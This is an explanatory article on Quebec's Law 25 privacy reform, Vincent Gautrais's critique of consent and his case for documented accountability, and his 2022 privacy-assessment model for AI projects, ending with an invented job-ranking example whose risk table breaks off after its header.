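# Vincent Gautrais on Quebec's Law 25: consent, documented compliance and automated decisions

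## Quebec's privacy reform and Gautrais's verdict on it

Quebec's National Assembly adopted Law 25 in 2021 as Bill 64. The law modernizes the province's rules on personal information, meaning information about a natural person that allows others to identify that person directly or indirectly. It amends about twenty older acts (Doray and Laberge, 2021, *Adoption du projet de loi 64*). The two most important are the Access Act, which covers personal information held by public bodies, and the Private Sector Act, which covers personal information held by businesses. A single regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI), enforces both.

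Vincent Gautrais, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, testified to the committee on the bill in September 2020. He supported the reform but doubted several parts of it. Gautrais is a member of the Quebec bar and has held the L.R. Wilson Chair in Information Technology and E-Commerce Law since June 2015. According to the profile *Vincent Gautrais*, from the Centre of Genomics and Policy, his research since 1992 has covered electronic contracts, online consumption, network security, internet dispute resolution, intellectual property and privacy.

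### What Law 25 changed

The government tabled the bill on 12 June 2020 and promised to give citizens back full control of their personal information. The Assembly approved it in principle by 120 votes to 0 in October 2020 and adopted it by 116 to 0 on 21 September 2021, according to the Assemblée nationale du Québec's legislative record, *Projet de loi n° 64*. The bill received assent on 22 September. It placed political parties under privacy duties for the first time, which the government stressed in *Projet de loi no 64* (2021), a release from the Cabinet du ministre délégué à la Transformation numérique gouvernementale.

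The new duties took effect in three stages, each on 22 September. From 2022, every business had to have a person in charge of protecting personal information. By default this is whoever has the highest authority in the firm, so in a small company the owner does the job unless they delegate it in writing. Businesses and public bodies also had to keep a register of confidentiality incidents, such as leaks and unauthorized access. If an incident creates a risk of serious injury, they must notify the CAI and the people affected.

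Most of the reform took effect in 2023. Organizations now need written governance policies and must follow stricter rules on consent. They must assess the privacy effects of certain projects in advance and tell people about decisions based only on automated processing. Before sending personal information outside Quebec, they must assess how well it will be protected at its destination. A business that offers the public a technological product with privacy settings must set them to the most protective level by default. The 2023 stage also introduced new penalties and the right to have certain links and pages taken out of circulation. The last stage, in 2024, added data portability, which lets people obtain the computerized information an organization collected from them in a structured, commonly used format, or have it sent to another organization.

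The penalties alarmed business more than any other part of the reform. The Private Sector Act now provides for administrative penalties, which the CAI imposes itself, and penal fines, which it seeks by prosecuting in court. The maximum administrative penalty is $50,000 for an individual and, for a company, $10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover in the previous fiscal year, whichever is greater. Penal fines range from $5,000 to $100,000 for an individual and, for a company, from $15,000 to $25 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. These fines double for a repeat offence. Before the reform, the fine for most first offences ran from $1,000 to $10,000. Public bodies still face much milder sanctions, with no administrative penalties and a maximum penal fine of $150,000.

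A business that has broken the rules can undertake to repair the failure, and if the CAI accepts the undertaking, it cannot impose an administrative penalty for the same acts. The CAI must publish its criteria for setting penalties, including the seriousness of the failure, the sensitivity of the information, the number of people affected and the offender's ability to pay. It also has a mandate to issue guidelines. The CAI had wanted the reform, and its president, Diane Poitras, called the proposed changes bold, ambitious and above all necessary in a press release (Commission d'accès à l'information, 2020).

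### The federal bills

Canada also has a federal privacy act for the private sector, PIPEDA, passed in 2000. It does not apply within a province whose own law Ottawa recognizes as substantially similar. Quebec has had a Private Sector Act since 1993 and obtained that recognition in 2003. PIPEDA still covers banks, airlines and telecommunications companies in Quebec, as well as information that crosses provincial borders in the course of business. A Quebec company with customers in Ontario may therefore have to comply with both laws, which is why business groups cared so much about what Ottawa would do.

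The federal government has tried three times to replace the privacy part of PIPEDA. It introduced Bill C-11 on 17 November 2020, seven weeks after the Quebec hearings closed. The bill was still in second-reading debate the following March and died on 15 August 2021, when Parliament was dissolved for an election. Bill C-27, introduced on 16 June 2022, proposed a privacy act, a tribunal to hear privacy cases and a separate act on artificial intelligence. It died when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, according to a timeline by the law firm Gowling WLG.

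The third attempt is Bill C-36, which Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for artificial intelligence, introduced on 15 June 2026. It would enact a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. The law firm Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) notes that the model remains consent-based. The bill would also recognize privacy as a fundamental right and set higher standards for children's data, according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children’s data, right to request deletion* (2026). An analysis on Mondaq lists the main departures from C-27: no tribunal, no accompanying act on artificial intelligence, and a new commissioner who would take over private-sector privacy from the federal Privacy Commissioner.

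Press accounts of the fines in C-36 differ. Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, reports a maximum of $10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, while Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) reports $25 million or 5 per cent. Both are probably right, because C-11 and C-27 each had these same two maximums, the lower for administrative penalties and the higher for offences.

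C-36 has moved slowly. The Parliament of Canada's page on *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) showed it at second reading in July, with no debate yet, and in mid-September Rijo described it as waiting for the fall session. No later step was known by early December 2026. The digital bill that did reach committee that autumn was C-34, which would ban social media accounts for people under 16. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, reported plans for at least 16 hours of hearings on it from the week of 16 November. Parliament Audit does not expect C-36 to take effect until about 2030, even if it passes, so PIPEDA will probably apply for some years.

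### Gautrais before the committee

The Assembly's Committee on Institutions heard witnesses on Bill 64 on four days between 22 and 29 September 2020. Gautrais seems to have filed no brief, since none of the 49 in the Assemblée nationale du Québec's *Briefs tabled under the order to the committee* bears his name. The source for his testimony is the *Summary of Special Consultations and Public Hearings on Québec's Bill 64* by the law firm Borden Ladner Gervais (BLG), not the official transcript. BLG's table paraphrases what each witness said and answered, so the wording is the firm's. BLG also had an interest in the hearings, since one of its lawyers, Éloïse Gratton, testified.

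Asked whether the bill struck a fair balance between businesses and individuals, Gautrais replied that it took privacy seriously and that its sanctions were reasonable, even though they came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. He had some doubts about the ceiling of 2 to 4 per cent of turnover, but BLG's table does not record what they were. He may have found the ceiling too high for Quebec, which would fit the general tone of the hearings. Law 25 kept the GDPR's percentages unchanged.

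This set Gautrais apart from the business witnesses. Gratton warned that large penalties could discourage innovation and proposed tying them to local revenue, since a multinational might prefer to leave a small market like Quebec. The Canadian Federation of Independent Business, which represents small firms, wanted a warning before any fine. Karl Delwaide and Antoine Aylwin, of the firm Fasken, wanted to limit administrative penalties to technical violations and leave serious cases to the courts, where defendants have stronger procedural guarantees. They also argued that the penal system could not be said to have failed, because nobody had ever applied the penal provisions already in the Private Sector Act. Their point about guarantees is a good one, but the second argument is weaker, because companies have little reason to fear a penal regime that goes unused for a quarter of a century.

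Bill 64 gave the CAI the job of both providing guidance and imposing sanctions, and Gautrais thought it would need more resources to meet the demand and shorten its delays. Delwaide and Aylwin gave the example of researchers who waited a long time for the CAI's authorization to use personal information because it lacked resources. Gautrais wanted the state to strengthen the CAI's role as a guide. In his view, it should identify the applicable norms and best practices, for instance on anonymization. When a committee member raised the idea of a support scheme for small businesses, Gautrais took this as a sign that the CAI was falling short as a guide, and said it could propose standard contracts and policies for firms to follow.

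Almost everyone could agree on the need for guidance. Gratton asked for guidelines in French and English, and the Conseil du patronat, the employers' council, asked for best practices and standard-form contracts. But the Conseil recommended exploring solutions and best practices rather than imposing penalties, whereas Gautrais accepted the bill's penalties and asked for guidance as well. The difference matters to his wider position. If organizations are to show their diligence through documents, as he would like, they need to know what a diligent organization does, and someone must be able to act when the documents show that an organization was not diligent.

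He was less enthusiastic about two rights that the bill took from Europe. The right to be forgotten lets people ask that information about them stop circulating, typically by having a search engine remove a link from the results for their name. Gautrais called it an imported concept and questioned whether it was feasible in Quebec. He had similar doubts about data portability, and wondered whether its appeal lay more in comfort than in protection. This concern has some merit, since moving one's data to a competing service is convenient and may help competition, but doesn't change how the first company handles the data.

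The Ligue des droits et libertés, a civil liberties group, worried instead that under the right to be forgotten, private companies would decide what to remove and would do so in their own interest. Legislators kept both this right and the right to portability but limited them. If circulating the information is not illegal, a person who wants it removed must show serious injury to their reputation or privacy, and that injury must clearly outweigh the public's interest in knowing and everyone's interest in free expression. The company still makes the first decision, so the Ligue's objection stands, although a person whose request is refused can go to the CAI. Portability covers only information collected from the person, not what the organization has inferred about them, a limit that Gratton had requested.

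### Whether to wait for Ottawa

Simon Jolin-Barrette, the minister responsible for the bill, asked Gautrais whether Quebec should be less ambitious and follow the North American context instead of Europe. Gautrais answered that Quebec should not lower its ambitions, but that the law had to fit Quebec. He considered privacy largely a matter of culture, and thought Quebec's relationship to it affected how courts and bodies such as the CAI interpret rights. He objected only to borrowed rules that Quebec's institutions might not know how to use, which explains how he could welcome European-style sanctions and still distrust the right to be forgotten.

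For business groups, the main danger was a mismatch with the rest of Canada. The Conseil du patronat wanted Quebec to act in concert with the federal and other provincial governments *before* the Assembly adopted the bill, arguing that borders mean little in a data-driven economy. The federation of Quebec's chambers of commerce feared that companies and researchers in artificial intelligence would leave if data became harder to obtain in Quebec than elsewhere. The independent business federation's brief, *Projet de loi n° 64* by Jeyabalaratnam and Vincent (2020), had a subtitle calling the bill an important reform that must not be rushed. Before the committee, Vincent pointed to the European Union, where one law covers every member state, and said that Quebec would not have to wait long because Ottawa was already working on its own reform.

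When asked about waiting, the cybersecurity expert Steve Waterhouse said that Quebec could not risk the delay. BLG's table does not show anyone asking Gautrais directly about this.

The case for waiting has weakened since the hearings. Six years later there is still no new federal act, so if Quebec had waited for one, its maximum fines would still be a few thousand dollars. Ottawa's bills were no gentler on fines. C-11, the reform Vincent was expecting, allowed fines of up to 5 per cent of global revenue, compared with 4 per cent in Quebec. The European comparison does not help much either, since the single law that covers all of Europe is the GDPR, the source of much that business disliked in Bill 64.

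The complaint about cost is harder to dismiss, because two sets of rules mean two sets of paperwork, which burden a firm with eight employees more than a bank. Vincent's federation asked the committee to exempt firms of ten people or fewer from the administrative formalities, and to allow 36 months before most provisions applied and 48 before any fines. The bill as tabled had allowed one year. The Assembly allowed two years for most provisions, including fines, and gave small firms no general exemption.

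## Why Gautrais prefers documented compliance to consent

The paperwork that small firms hoped to avoid is the part of Law 25 closest to Gautrais's thinking. Since at least 2014, he has argued that privacy law relies too heavily on people clicking "I accept" and should focus more on the organizations that hold their data. His alternative is accountability, the principle that whoever controls personal information is responsible for protecting it and must be able to show what they did. To do so, they must document their policies, assessments and practices in writing.

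### The case against consent

Gautrais's criticism of consent starts with electronic contracts, the subject of his doctoral thesis. In 2017 he told the House of Commons ethics committee, which was reviewing PIPEDA, that people don't read privacy contracts and have no realistic chance to. An electronic contract can be any length, so a company can bury its practices in pages of terms. Lawmakers had intended consent to give individuals some control over their data, but Gautrais said it had come to protect companies instead. He also said the Supreme Court of Canada had missed a chance to fight the practice in its 2007 Dell Computer decision.

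One popular fix is to replace opt-out with opt-in, so that a company cannot use the data until the person actively agrees. Gautrais had liked this idea for years but no longer expected much from it. He said even a clear contract is inaccessible to the average person because of its length, its legal vocabulary, its hyperlinks and the speed at which people move through a website. He cited an American researcher who had compared terms that users must click to accept with terms merely posted on the site. Requiring a click had practically no effect on reading; the English version of his testimony says "only 0.36% of people read the contract further".

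The figure could be the share of people who read the contract or the increase in readers that the button produced, but it is negligible either way. Gautrais did not name the researcher. The description fits Florencia Marotta-Wurgler, a law professor at New York University who has measured how rarely online shoppers open software licences. If she is the source, the figure doesn't come from privacy policies, though there is little reason to think people read those more often.

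In *Proposition de Règlement général sur la protection des données*, a 2014 article on the draft GDPR, Gautrais had already described a shift from consent as "protection" to consent as "permission". People agree to so much that they can no longer tell what they have agreed to, and their consent becomes a blank cheque. He thought the law should demand more of consent to the use of personal information than of consent to an ordinary contract, because personal information is tied to rights of personality and because people can withdraw their consent later. He liked the comparison that the Canadian scholar Ian Kerr and colleagues drew between consent and a licence, which allows limited use of the information without transferring ownership.

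Gautrais's best example involves a Quebec ministry that offered citizens a secure way to identify themselves online. Citizens typed in a line from their tax return, which the government checked and then destroyed. The ministry also asked for consent, but had trouble explaining what people were consenting to. The consent was the only information it kept. He thought the request had irritated people at best and frightened them at worst, even though the operation posed no risk to them.

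He also thinks some requests should be off limits even if the person consents. He told the MPs about a law office that asked an internship candidate for a Facebook password, and mentioned a study in which 48 per cent of users would trade their password for a chocolate bar. The first draft of the GDPR made consent invalid if there was a significant imbalance between the two sides. Gautrais welcomed this rule and regretted that the European Parliament's rapporteur, Jan Philipp Albrecht, replaced it with a weaker one.

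With big data and artificial intelligence, even the company may be unable to say what the person is agreeing to. Gautrais challenged any company to explain properly to its users how it uses their information in such systems. He proposed more exceptions to consent, but a company would have to present its case to specialists at the federal Privacy Commissioner's office, who would assess the guarantees it offered in return for using the data. His model was Quebec's Access Act, which in some cases lets public bodies share personal information under a written agreement without asking the people concerned.

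By 2020, when he appeared before the Quebec committee, Gautrais was calling consent a bad tool for protection. According to BLG's summary, he argued that the rules presume people are informed and interested, and that the state uses consent to shift responsibility onto them. He distinguished patients, who have a particular interest in understanding what they agree to, from users of online platforms, whose consent he considered illusory. He found it taxing to ask people for consent again whenever the purpose changed, as Bill 64 proposed, and suggested a broader notion of "purpose" and wider exceptions.

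Few people would dispute that almost nobody reads the terms. That alone may not justify asking for consent less often, since people can refuse terms they haven't read, but refusing is often difficult too. *Transparence et vie privée* (2026), the latest five-year report from Quebec's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, cites a 2024 international study that found at least one manipulative design in 97 per cent of the websites and apps examined. The cybersecurity expert Steve Waterhouse agreed in 2020 that people will not read privacy policies, but still held them responsible for informing themselves. That seems unfair if the policies are too long to read and the buttons steer people towards agreeing.

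### What documentation would do instead

Gautrais traces the problem to the age of databases, when lawmakers wrote the first privacy rules. Protecting data then meant keeping it in one place, and anyone who wanted to pass it on needed an exception, usually consent. Today information circulates constantly, often to provide a better service. He therefore wants the law to focus on what the holder does with the data after collecting it.

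In the 2014 article, Gautrais saw a near-consensus forming around this approach. Because the processing is so complex, regulators should evaluate the diligence of the organization responsible for it, focusing more on "who" than on "what". He compared this to electronic documents, which lack some guarantees that paper has in its physical form and so need external ones, such as a record of how someone handled them. An organization that holds personal information should likewise document how it handles that information, so that others can judge how careful it was.

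The file would cover the whole life of the data. The organization may analyse the risks before using the data. During use, it accounts for how it stores and shares the data and gives people access to their own information. If there is a leak, it notifies the authority and the people affected. Gautrais conceded that such notices frighten people, but he thought they were often the best way to limit the damage, because the people affected are best placed to see what might follow.

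The idea was not entirely new in 2014, since guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had included it in 1980 and PIPEDA had it too. Gautrais was impressed by how the European draft enforced it. Organizations had to keep a record of all their processing, containing eight types of information, and make it available to the national authority. An organization that deliberately or negligently failed to keep adequate documentation risked a fine of up to €500,000 or, for a company, 1 per cent of worldwide turnover. Gautrais somewhat envied this system because he considered Canada's own incredibly weak. In 2017 he asked MPs for financial penalties and for an end to the federal commissioner's practice of hiding the names of companies in its decisions.

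Gautrais recognized the danger in letting organizations describe their own diligence, writing that the organization "legislates" to some extent on its own fate. Part of his answer is a layer of shared norms between statute and contract, such as codes and standards that describe good practice. He thought public and private bodies could write these together, and that courts might recognize them if the process was representative and allowed real dialogue between competing interests. But he was suspicious of some standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and repeated his colleague Nicolas Vermeys's complaint about an "industry" that charges for copies of national standards with surprisingly little in them.

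### How much of this is in Law 25

Law 25 contains most of what Gautrais described: advance assessments, governance policies, a person in charge, an incident register and fines. But it does not require organizations to keep an internal register of their privacy impact assessments, which makes it harder for an inspector to see which projects were not assessed.

Yet consent is still at the centre of the law. The Commission d'accès à l'information's *Lignes directrices 2023-1* (2023) are entirely about what makes consent valid. It must be clear, free, informed and specific, and it lasts only as long as the purpose requires. The organization must ask for it separately for each purpose, in understandable terms and apart from other information. Consent that doesn't meet these requirements has no effect. Consent must be express for sensitive information but can be implied in other cases.

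Law 25 also created a presumption of consent. If an organization properly informs people when it collects their information and they then provide it, the law presumes that they agree to the uses and recipients it announced. The presumption spares people another click, but it looks a lot like the "permission" Gautrais complained about, because it depends on a notice that few people will read.

The Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI) consulted on a draft of the guidelines from 16 May to 2 July 2023 and received about 570 comments from 50 participants, according to its *Document de rétroaction* (2023). Gautrais co-signed a response that June. It was probably the brief the CAI attributes to a group of university experts, but the CAI summarized all the comments anonymously, so its document does not show what that group asked for.

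Contrary to what Gautrais recommended in 2017 and 2020, the CAI reads exceptions to consent narrowly, following its own case law, and tells organizations to prefer consent when circumstances allow. One of its reasons is that Quebec law gives people no right to object when an organization relies on an exception. This is a real drawback of Gautrais's proposal, because people can at least withhold consent, however poorly it works.

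In the draft, the CAI tried to make up for this with documentation. Citing the accountability principle in the Private Sector Act, it said organizations should clearly describe what they do without consent. BLG's *Mémoire concernant les lignes directrices sur les critères de validité du consentement* listed this among the interpretations that the firm thought went beyond the law. Others warned that the list of possible exceptions would be endless. The CAI kept the idea but labelled it good practice, and allowed organizations to mention only the exceptions they were most likely to use. This compromise was sensible because people cannot complain about a use they don't know about.

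Proof of consent was disputed too. Gowling WLG objected to the way the draft applied a duty to demonstrate compliance, and some participants wanted the passage removed because, they argued, proof has nothing to do with whether consent is valid. The CAI kept it, reasoning that an organization that cannot document implied consent may need to ask for express consent instead. Participants also asked how to reconcile better proof with the duty to collect less information, the same tension as in the case of the ministry that kept nothing except the consent. The CAI did not resolve this tension, and it withdrew its examples about recording phone calls to document consent because it considered each case too dependent on context.

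The CAI's guidelines are a fair test of Gautrais's idea of shared norms because they are not binding and came out of a dialogue with the organizations that would use them. Many of those organizations still complained that the CAI was inventing obligations, and it responded by distinguishing more clearly between what the law requires and what the CAI only recommends. The dialogue was also weak by Gautrais's own standard of representativeness. Of the 19 organizations that sent briefs by invitation, 11 were specialized law firms or private-sector associations and only two were civil society groups.

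### Who checks the documents

At the 2020 hearings, the Ligue des droits et libertés opposed wider exceptions to consent. It argued that letting organizations use and disclose information without consent contradicted the purpose of the bill, and it wanted people to opt in. But it also wanted the law to forbid collecting unnecessary information even when the person agrees, which is close to Gautrais's view that people cannot consent to everything.

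Gautrais and the Ligue disagreed most clearly about research. Organizations had previously needed the CAI's approval before disclosing personal information for research without consent. Bill 64 replaced that approval with a privacy impact assessment by the organization. Gautrais listed the research exception among those worth creating and even extending, while the Ligue wanted a stronger role for the CAI. The Ligue was arguably closer to what Gautrais had told MPs in 2017, when he wanted the regulator's specialists to assess the guarantees. If an organization can assess its own project without showing anyone the result, people get very little in return for losing their say.

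Gautrais's allies on consent are another reason for caution. Éloïse Gratton of BLG, whose firm advises businesses, also told the committee that relying too much on consent gives a false sense of protection. She wanted Quebec to borrow other legal grounds from Europe, including a company's legitimate business interest. She may well be right about consent. But documentation protects people only if somebody eventually reads it, and companies benefit from a new exception immediately.

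Small firms, by contrast, worried about the cost of the paperwork. The standard contracts and policies that Gautrais wanted from the CAI would save them money, but copying a template doesn't show that a firm protects personal information, which was roughly his own objection to the ISO standards. This hardly matters for a shop with eight employees and a mailing list, but it would for a small company that sells health data, so it makes more sense to set the burden by risk than by size.

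### The regulator's doubts in 2026

In its 2026 report, the CAI takes a position on consent close to Gautrais's. It observes that Quebec's laws still rest on principles more than 50 years old, which assume that a person knowingly gives information to an organization. Organizations now observe or infer much of this information, and people often have no direct contact with the company that holds it. The CAI says Law 25 strengthened individual control without questioning that approach. It doubts that the approach protects privacy well enough, especially given the imbalance of power between individuals and large organizations.

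It criticized documentation more harshly than Gautrais has. In its view, duties to keep records, give notice and carry out assessments do more to legitimize what organizations do than to limit it. They sometimes heavily burden low-risk practices, and sometimes let risky ones continue as long as the organization follows the procedure. This is the most serious criticism of Gautrais's position, and it comes from the body that would have to check the documents. His reply in 2014 was outside inspection backed by fines, which deals with poor record-keeping but not with harmful practices that are well documented.

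The CAI would keep both tools. It wants to let people set their consent preferences once, through an automatic signal that refuses by default, and would bar websites that receive the signal from asking again. Organizations would have to summarize their privacy policies simply, perhaps in graphic form, an idea Gautrais had praised in the European draft. They would also have to give people the relevant information when they make a choice and keep a register of their impact assessments.

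Consent also remains part of enforcement. In May 2026, the Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI) and its federal, Albertan and British Columbian counterparts published their joint investigation of ChatGPT. The CAI's *Résultats de l'enquête conjointe sur OpenAI* (2026) reports recommendations to the company on consent and on how long it keeps personal information. Nine years earlier, Gautrais had told MPs that consent could not work in practice for artificial intelligence.

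For the longer term, the CAI wants a broad public debate, possibly led by a special commission, on a new approach to complement the current one. Its suggestions include explicit bans on some practices, collective management of data, and advance controls on technology, inspired by product-safety law. The government may not act soon. Farmilo warned in *Quebec's access and privacy watchdog seeks a sweeping overhaul* that the report "may go nowhere fast". Gautrais made no known public statement between 2024 and 2026 on the report, or on consent and documentation more generally. He would probably accept some of the bans, since he has long thought that an employer should not be able to ask for a candidate's password, even if it records the answer carefully.

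## How an AI project is assessed under the 2022 model

The privacy impact assessment is the document required by Law 25 that comes closest to what Gautrais had proposed. Before going ahead with a project, an organization assesses whether the project complies with the law, how it could harm people's privacy and how to reduce that risk. In March 2022, eighteen months before most of this duty took effect, Gautrais and Nicolas Aubin, a lawyer at the firm Cain Lamarre, published a model for assessing projects that use artificial intelligence.

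### When the law requires an assessment

A business must assess the privacy impact of any project to acquire, develop or overhaul an information system or electronic service that involves personal information. It must also assess transfers outside Quebec and disclosures without consent for research or statistics. The current guide from the regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, lists two more situations that apply only to public bodies (*Conducting a Privacy Impact Assessment*, 2025, unofficial English translation by BLG).

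The rule on information systems covers most AI projects. According to *Assessment Model of Factors Relating to Data Flow* (Gautrais and Aubin, 2022), Bill 64 originally applied it to existing systems as well as new ones. Legislators added the words "acquire, develop or overhaul" because of the cost to the public service of assessing every system already in use. The exemption for existing systems also covers businesses, so a company that installed a hiring tool in 2021 has no duty under this rule to assess the tool until it overhauls it. It is unclear whether retraining the tool on new data would count as an overhaul.

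The exemption does not cover transfers out of the province. Gautrais and Aubin think a company that keeps sending information outside Quebec must do an assessment even if it started sending it before the reform. Many AI services run on servers elsewhere, so some of the systems that the amendment spared probably need an assessment anyway.

Under the GDPR, only projects that pose a high risk need an assessment. Quebec sets no such threshold, but the assessment must be proportionate to the sensitivity of the information, the purpose of its use, its quantity, its distribution and the medium that holds it. Under the CAI's guide, an organization can document the assessment of a small project with minutes or emails that show its reasoning.

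### A wider assessment for AI

Quebec's assessment covers risks to privacy, whereas the European one covers risks to people's rights and freedoms in general. Gautrais and Aubin considered privacy too narrow for AI, since a system can discriminate against people without leaking anything about them. In their *Modèle d'évaluation des facteurs relatifs à la circulation des données* (2022), they therefore proposed a data-flow assessment (EFCD in French). It contains everything the law requires in a privacy impact assessment and adds explainability and non-discrimination. They chose the word "flow" because they think personal information gets its value from circulating.

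Gautrais and Aubin adapted the model's format from d.pia.lab, a research group in Brussels, and took its principles from a guide by OBVIA, a Quebec-based research network on the effects of AI. The model is for private organizations only. They describe the assessment as an ongoing process that starts when the project does, and they want the assessor to revise it whenever new risks appear or the project changes direction.

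In Part A, the assessor describes the project, its objectives, the people responsible for it, and the groups it affects, with the rough size of each group. The assessor then lists the personal information and follows it from collection to destruction or anonymization. The list includes information the company infers, such as a consumer profile, and information it passes to its subsidiaries.

Part B is the core of the model. The assessor examines the project under seven principles:

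- **Responsibility:** who is accountable for the information, including an AI manager with the skill and authority to change how the system works.
- **Social justification:** whether the project has a legitimate purpose and uses personal information lawfully.
- **Transparency:** what the company tells the public and the people concerned.
- **Security:** protection against theft and loss, and against attacks specific to AI, such as extracting training data from a finished system.
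- **Explainability:** whether people can understand an automated decision about them.
- **Accuracy, rectification and review:** whether the information and the decisions are correct, and how people can challenge them.
- **Non-discrimination:** whether the system treats people unfairly because of who they are.

For each principle, the assessor identifies the applicable norms, the risks and the measures already in place. The assessor then scores each remaining risk, recommends further measures and scores the residual risk, which is the risk that would remain after those measures. The model uses the same three levels for probability and impact.

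| Score | Probability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1) | It is impossible or unlikely that the risk will materialize | The risk will not significantly affect or harm the people concerned |
| Moderate (2) | It is possible or probable | It will moderately affect or harm them |
| High (3) | It is very likely | It will significantly affect or harm them |

The assessor then gives the risk an overall score of Low (1), Moderate (2) or High (3). Gautrais and Aubin provide no formula for combining probability and impact, and they allow assessors to use a different scoring system.

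The impact score depends on how sensitive the information is, how likely someone is to use it for harm, what the consequences would be and how many people would be affected. Gautrais and Aubin took the first three factors from Law 25's rules on confidentiality incidents and added the fourth. The factors work well for data breaches. For example, an intrusion into a well-protected server full of financial records is unlikely but would have a high impact, because thieves could use the records for identity theft. The factors fit discrimination less well, because it can happen without anyone intending harm.

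In Part C, the assessor decides whether the project meets each principle and recommends the main changes, which may include dropping an operation that is too risky. The person in charge of protecting personal information accepts or rejects the recommendations, assigns someone to carry out the accepted ones and sets a timeline. Finally, the assessor judges whether the project's benefits justify its risks.

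### Whether the project is justified

Under social justification, the assessor looks first at the project as a whole and then at each use of personal information. The project must address a real concern, ideally one that the company can document. Gautrais and Aubin then borrow from the Oakes test, which the Supreme Court of Canada set out in 1986 to decide whether a limit on a constitutional right is justified. The project must be rationally connected to its objective and intrude on privacy as little as possible, and its benefits must outweigh its harms. They leave the comparison of benefits and harms to Part C because the assessor must identify the harms first.

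If a less intrusive alternative exists, the assessor must describe it and examine the company's reasons for rejecting it. Whether an alternative seems adequate depends largely on how the company words its objective. A simple checklist of qualifications might be enough if the aim is to fill jobs faster, but not if the aim is to rank candidates with AI. The model would be stronger if it warned assessors that wording an objective in terms of AI rules out alternatives that don't use it.

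Each collection of information must also be necessary for a purpose that the company set beforehand. According to the CAI, consent cannot make up for a lack of necessity. A company that wants to use the information for something else generally needs consent, but it can do without if:

- the new purpose has a direct and relevant connection with the original one;
- the use clearly benefits the person;
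- the use is necessary to prevent fraud or improve security;
- the use is necessary to provide a product or service that the person requested; or
- the use is necessary for study, research or statistics, and the information is de-identified.

Gautrais and Aubin do not say which of these exceptions, if any, lets a company train an AI system on information it collected for another reason, which is a serious gap in a model about AI. A bank that trains a fraud detector on past transactions has a good case under the fraud exception. A retailer that trains a sales tool on customer complaints would struggle to show a direct connection to the purpose for which it collected them, and it is debatable whether developing a commercial product counts as research. Where no exception clearly applies, it is safer to ask for consent or anonymize the information.

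The model covers what happens after training. If a person has their information deleted, the company does not necessarily have to delete every system trained on it, but it may have to delete a system from which someone could infer personal information.

### De-identified and anonymized information

Gautrais and Aubin recommend including a glossary in every assessment, because privacy laws define the same words differently. In Quebec, information is de-identified once it no longer identifies a person *directly*. The abandoned federal Bill C-11 was stricter. It required that the information not identify anyone and that nobody be able to use it to identify someone in reasonably foreseeable circumstances, even by combining it with other information. If a company replaces the names in a file with codes but keeps birth dates, postal codes and job titles, the file is de-identified in Quebec. It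 probably would not have been under C-11, because a few of these details together can identify one person.

De-identified information is still personal information, and a company that uses it must take reasonable steps to prevent anyone from identifying people again. Gautrais and Aubin warn against building codes from initials and birth dates. They suggest a counter, a random number generator or a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length code. Hashing needs more care than they indicate, because if a company only hashes email addresses, anyone with a list of addresses can hash them too and match the results.

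Anonymized information must irreversibly stop identifying a person, directly or indirectly. During the hearings, the CAI and others called this virtually impossible. Legislators responded by requiring only that irreversibility be "at all times, reasonably foreseeable in the circumstances", which the minister took to mean that reasonable efforts are enough. Gautrais and Aubin still advise caution before calling information anonymized. At a minimum, it should be impossible to single out a person, link separate data sets about them or infer anything new about them. Even then, a Quebec company can use the information only for serious and legitimate purposes, whereas the GDPR does not apply to anonymized data.

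They also compare C-11's definition of a breach with Quebec's definition of a confidentiality incident. C-11 covered the loss of information, or unauthorized access or disclosure, that resulted from failed or missing safeguards. Quebec's definition includes any use that the law does not authorize. Training an AI system on information that the company had no right to reuse could therefore be an incident in itself, even if the information never leaves the company.

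### Discrimination

Neither Bill 64 nor C-11 dealt directly with discrimination by AI. But Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, age, religion, disability and social condition, so in this part of the model, companies mostly check for something that was already illegal.

A system discriminates directly if, for example, it puts candidates at a disadvantage because they identify as Indigenous. It discriminates indirectly if it relies on information that is strongly correlated with a prohibited ground, as salary and postal code can be with skin colour. The assessor must also consider discrimination on several grounds at once, which may not show up when each ground is examined separately.

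Gautrais and Aubin trace the causes to three stages. During development, the company may choose a vague target. In their example, an algorithm that separates "good" job candidates from "bad" ones would depend on the beliefs of whoever labelled the data. During training, the data may be biased or include too many or too few members of a vulnerable group. A system that keeps learning from its users can also pick up their prejudices. Finally, a company may use the system on people it was not designed for.

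The first safeguards are a strategy and a person with enough authority to carry it out. The company checks its data, tests the system throughout its life and may need to give the public a way to report problems. It may also have to recalibrate the system so that it does not unreasonably favour one group or make more errors for members of a disadvantaged group than for others.

These two corrections can conflict. If 50 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another meet a job's requirements, a system that makes no mistakes will select the two groups at different rates. Forcing the rates to match means rejecting qualified people from the first group or accepting unqualified people from the second. Gautrais and Aubin acknowledge that recalibration can reduce accuracy or harm other vulnerable groups, but leave the company to find the balance.

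A company may need to collect sensitive information, such as skin colour, to test whether its AI system is biased. The European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, had a provision allowing this for high-risk systems. Gautrais and Aubin found no equivalent in Bill 64 and thought businesses needed one.

### An invented example: ranking job applications

A hypothetical Quebec grocery chain receives 8,000 job applications a year and wants a tool to rank them so that recruiters can choose whom to interview. An Ontario supplier would train and run the tool. It would train it on 30,000 old applications, using store managers' past hiring decisions as examples of good and bad candidates. The figures and scores are also invented, but the scales are those of the 2022 model.

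In Part A, the assessor lists the information that candidates enter in an online form (names, email addresses, postal codes, education and work history) and the ranking that the tool infers. The supplier is outside Quebec, so the chain must assess the transfer as well as the new system, and must have a written agreement with the supplier. The chain already encrypts the files and hides names from the tool. In Part B, the assessor identifies three main risks.

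| Risk | Probability | Impact | Overall | Recommended measures | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
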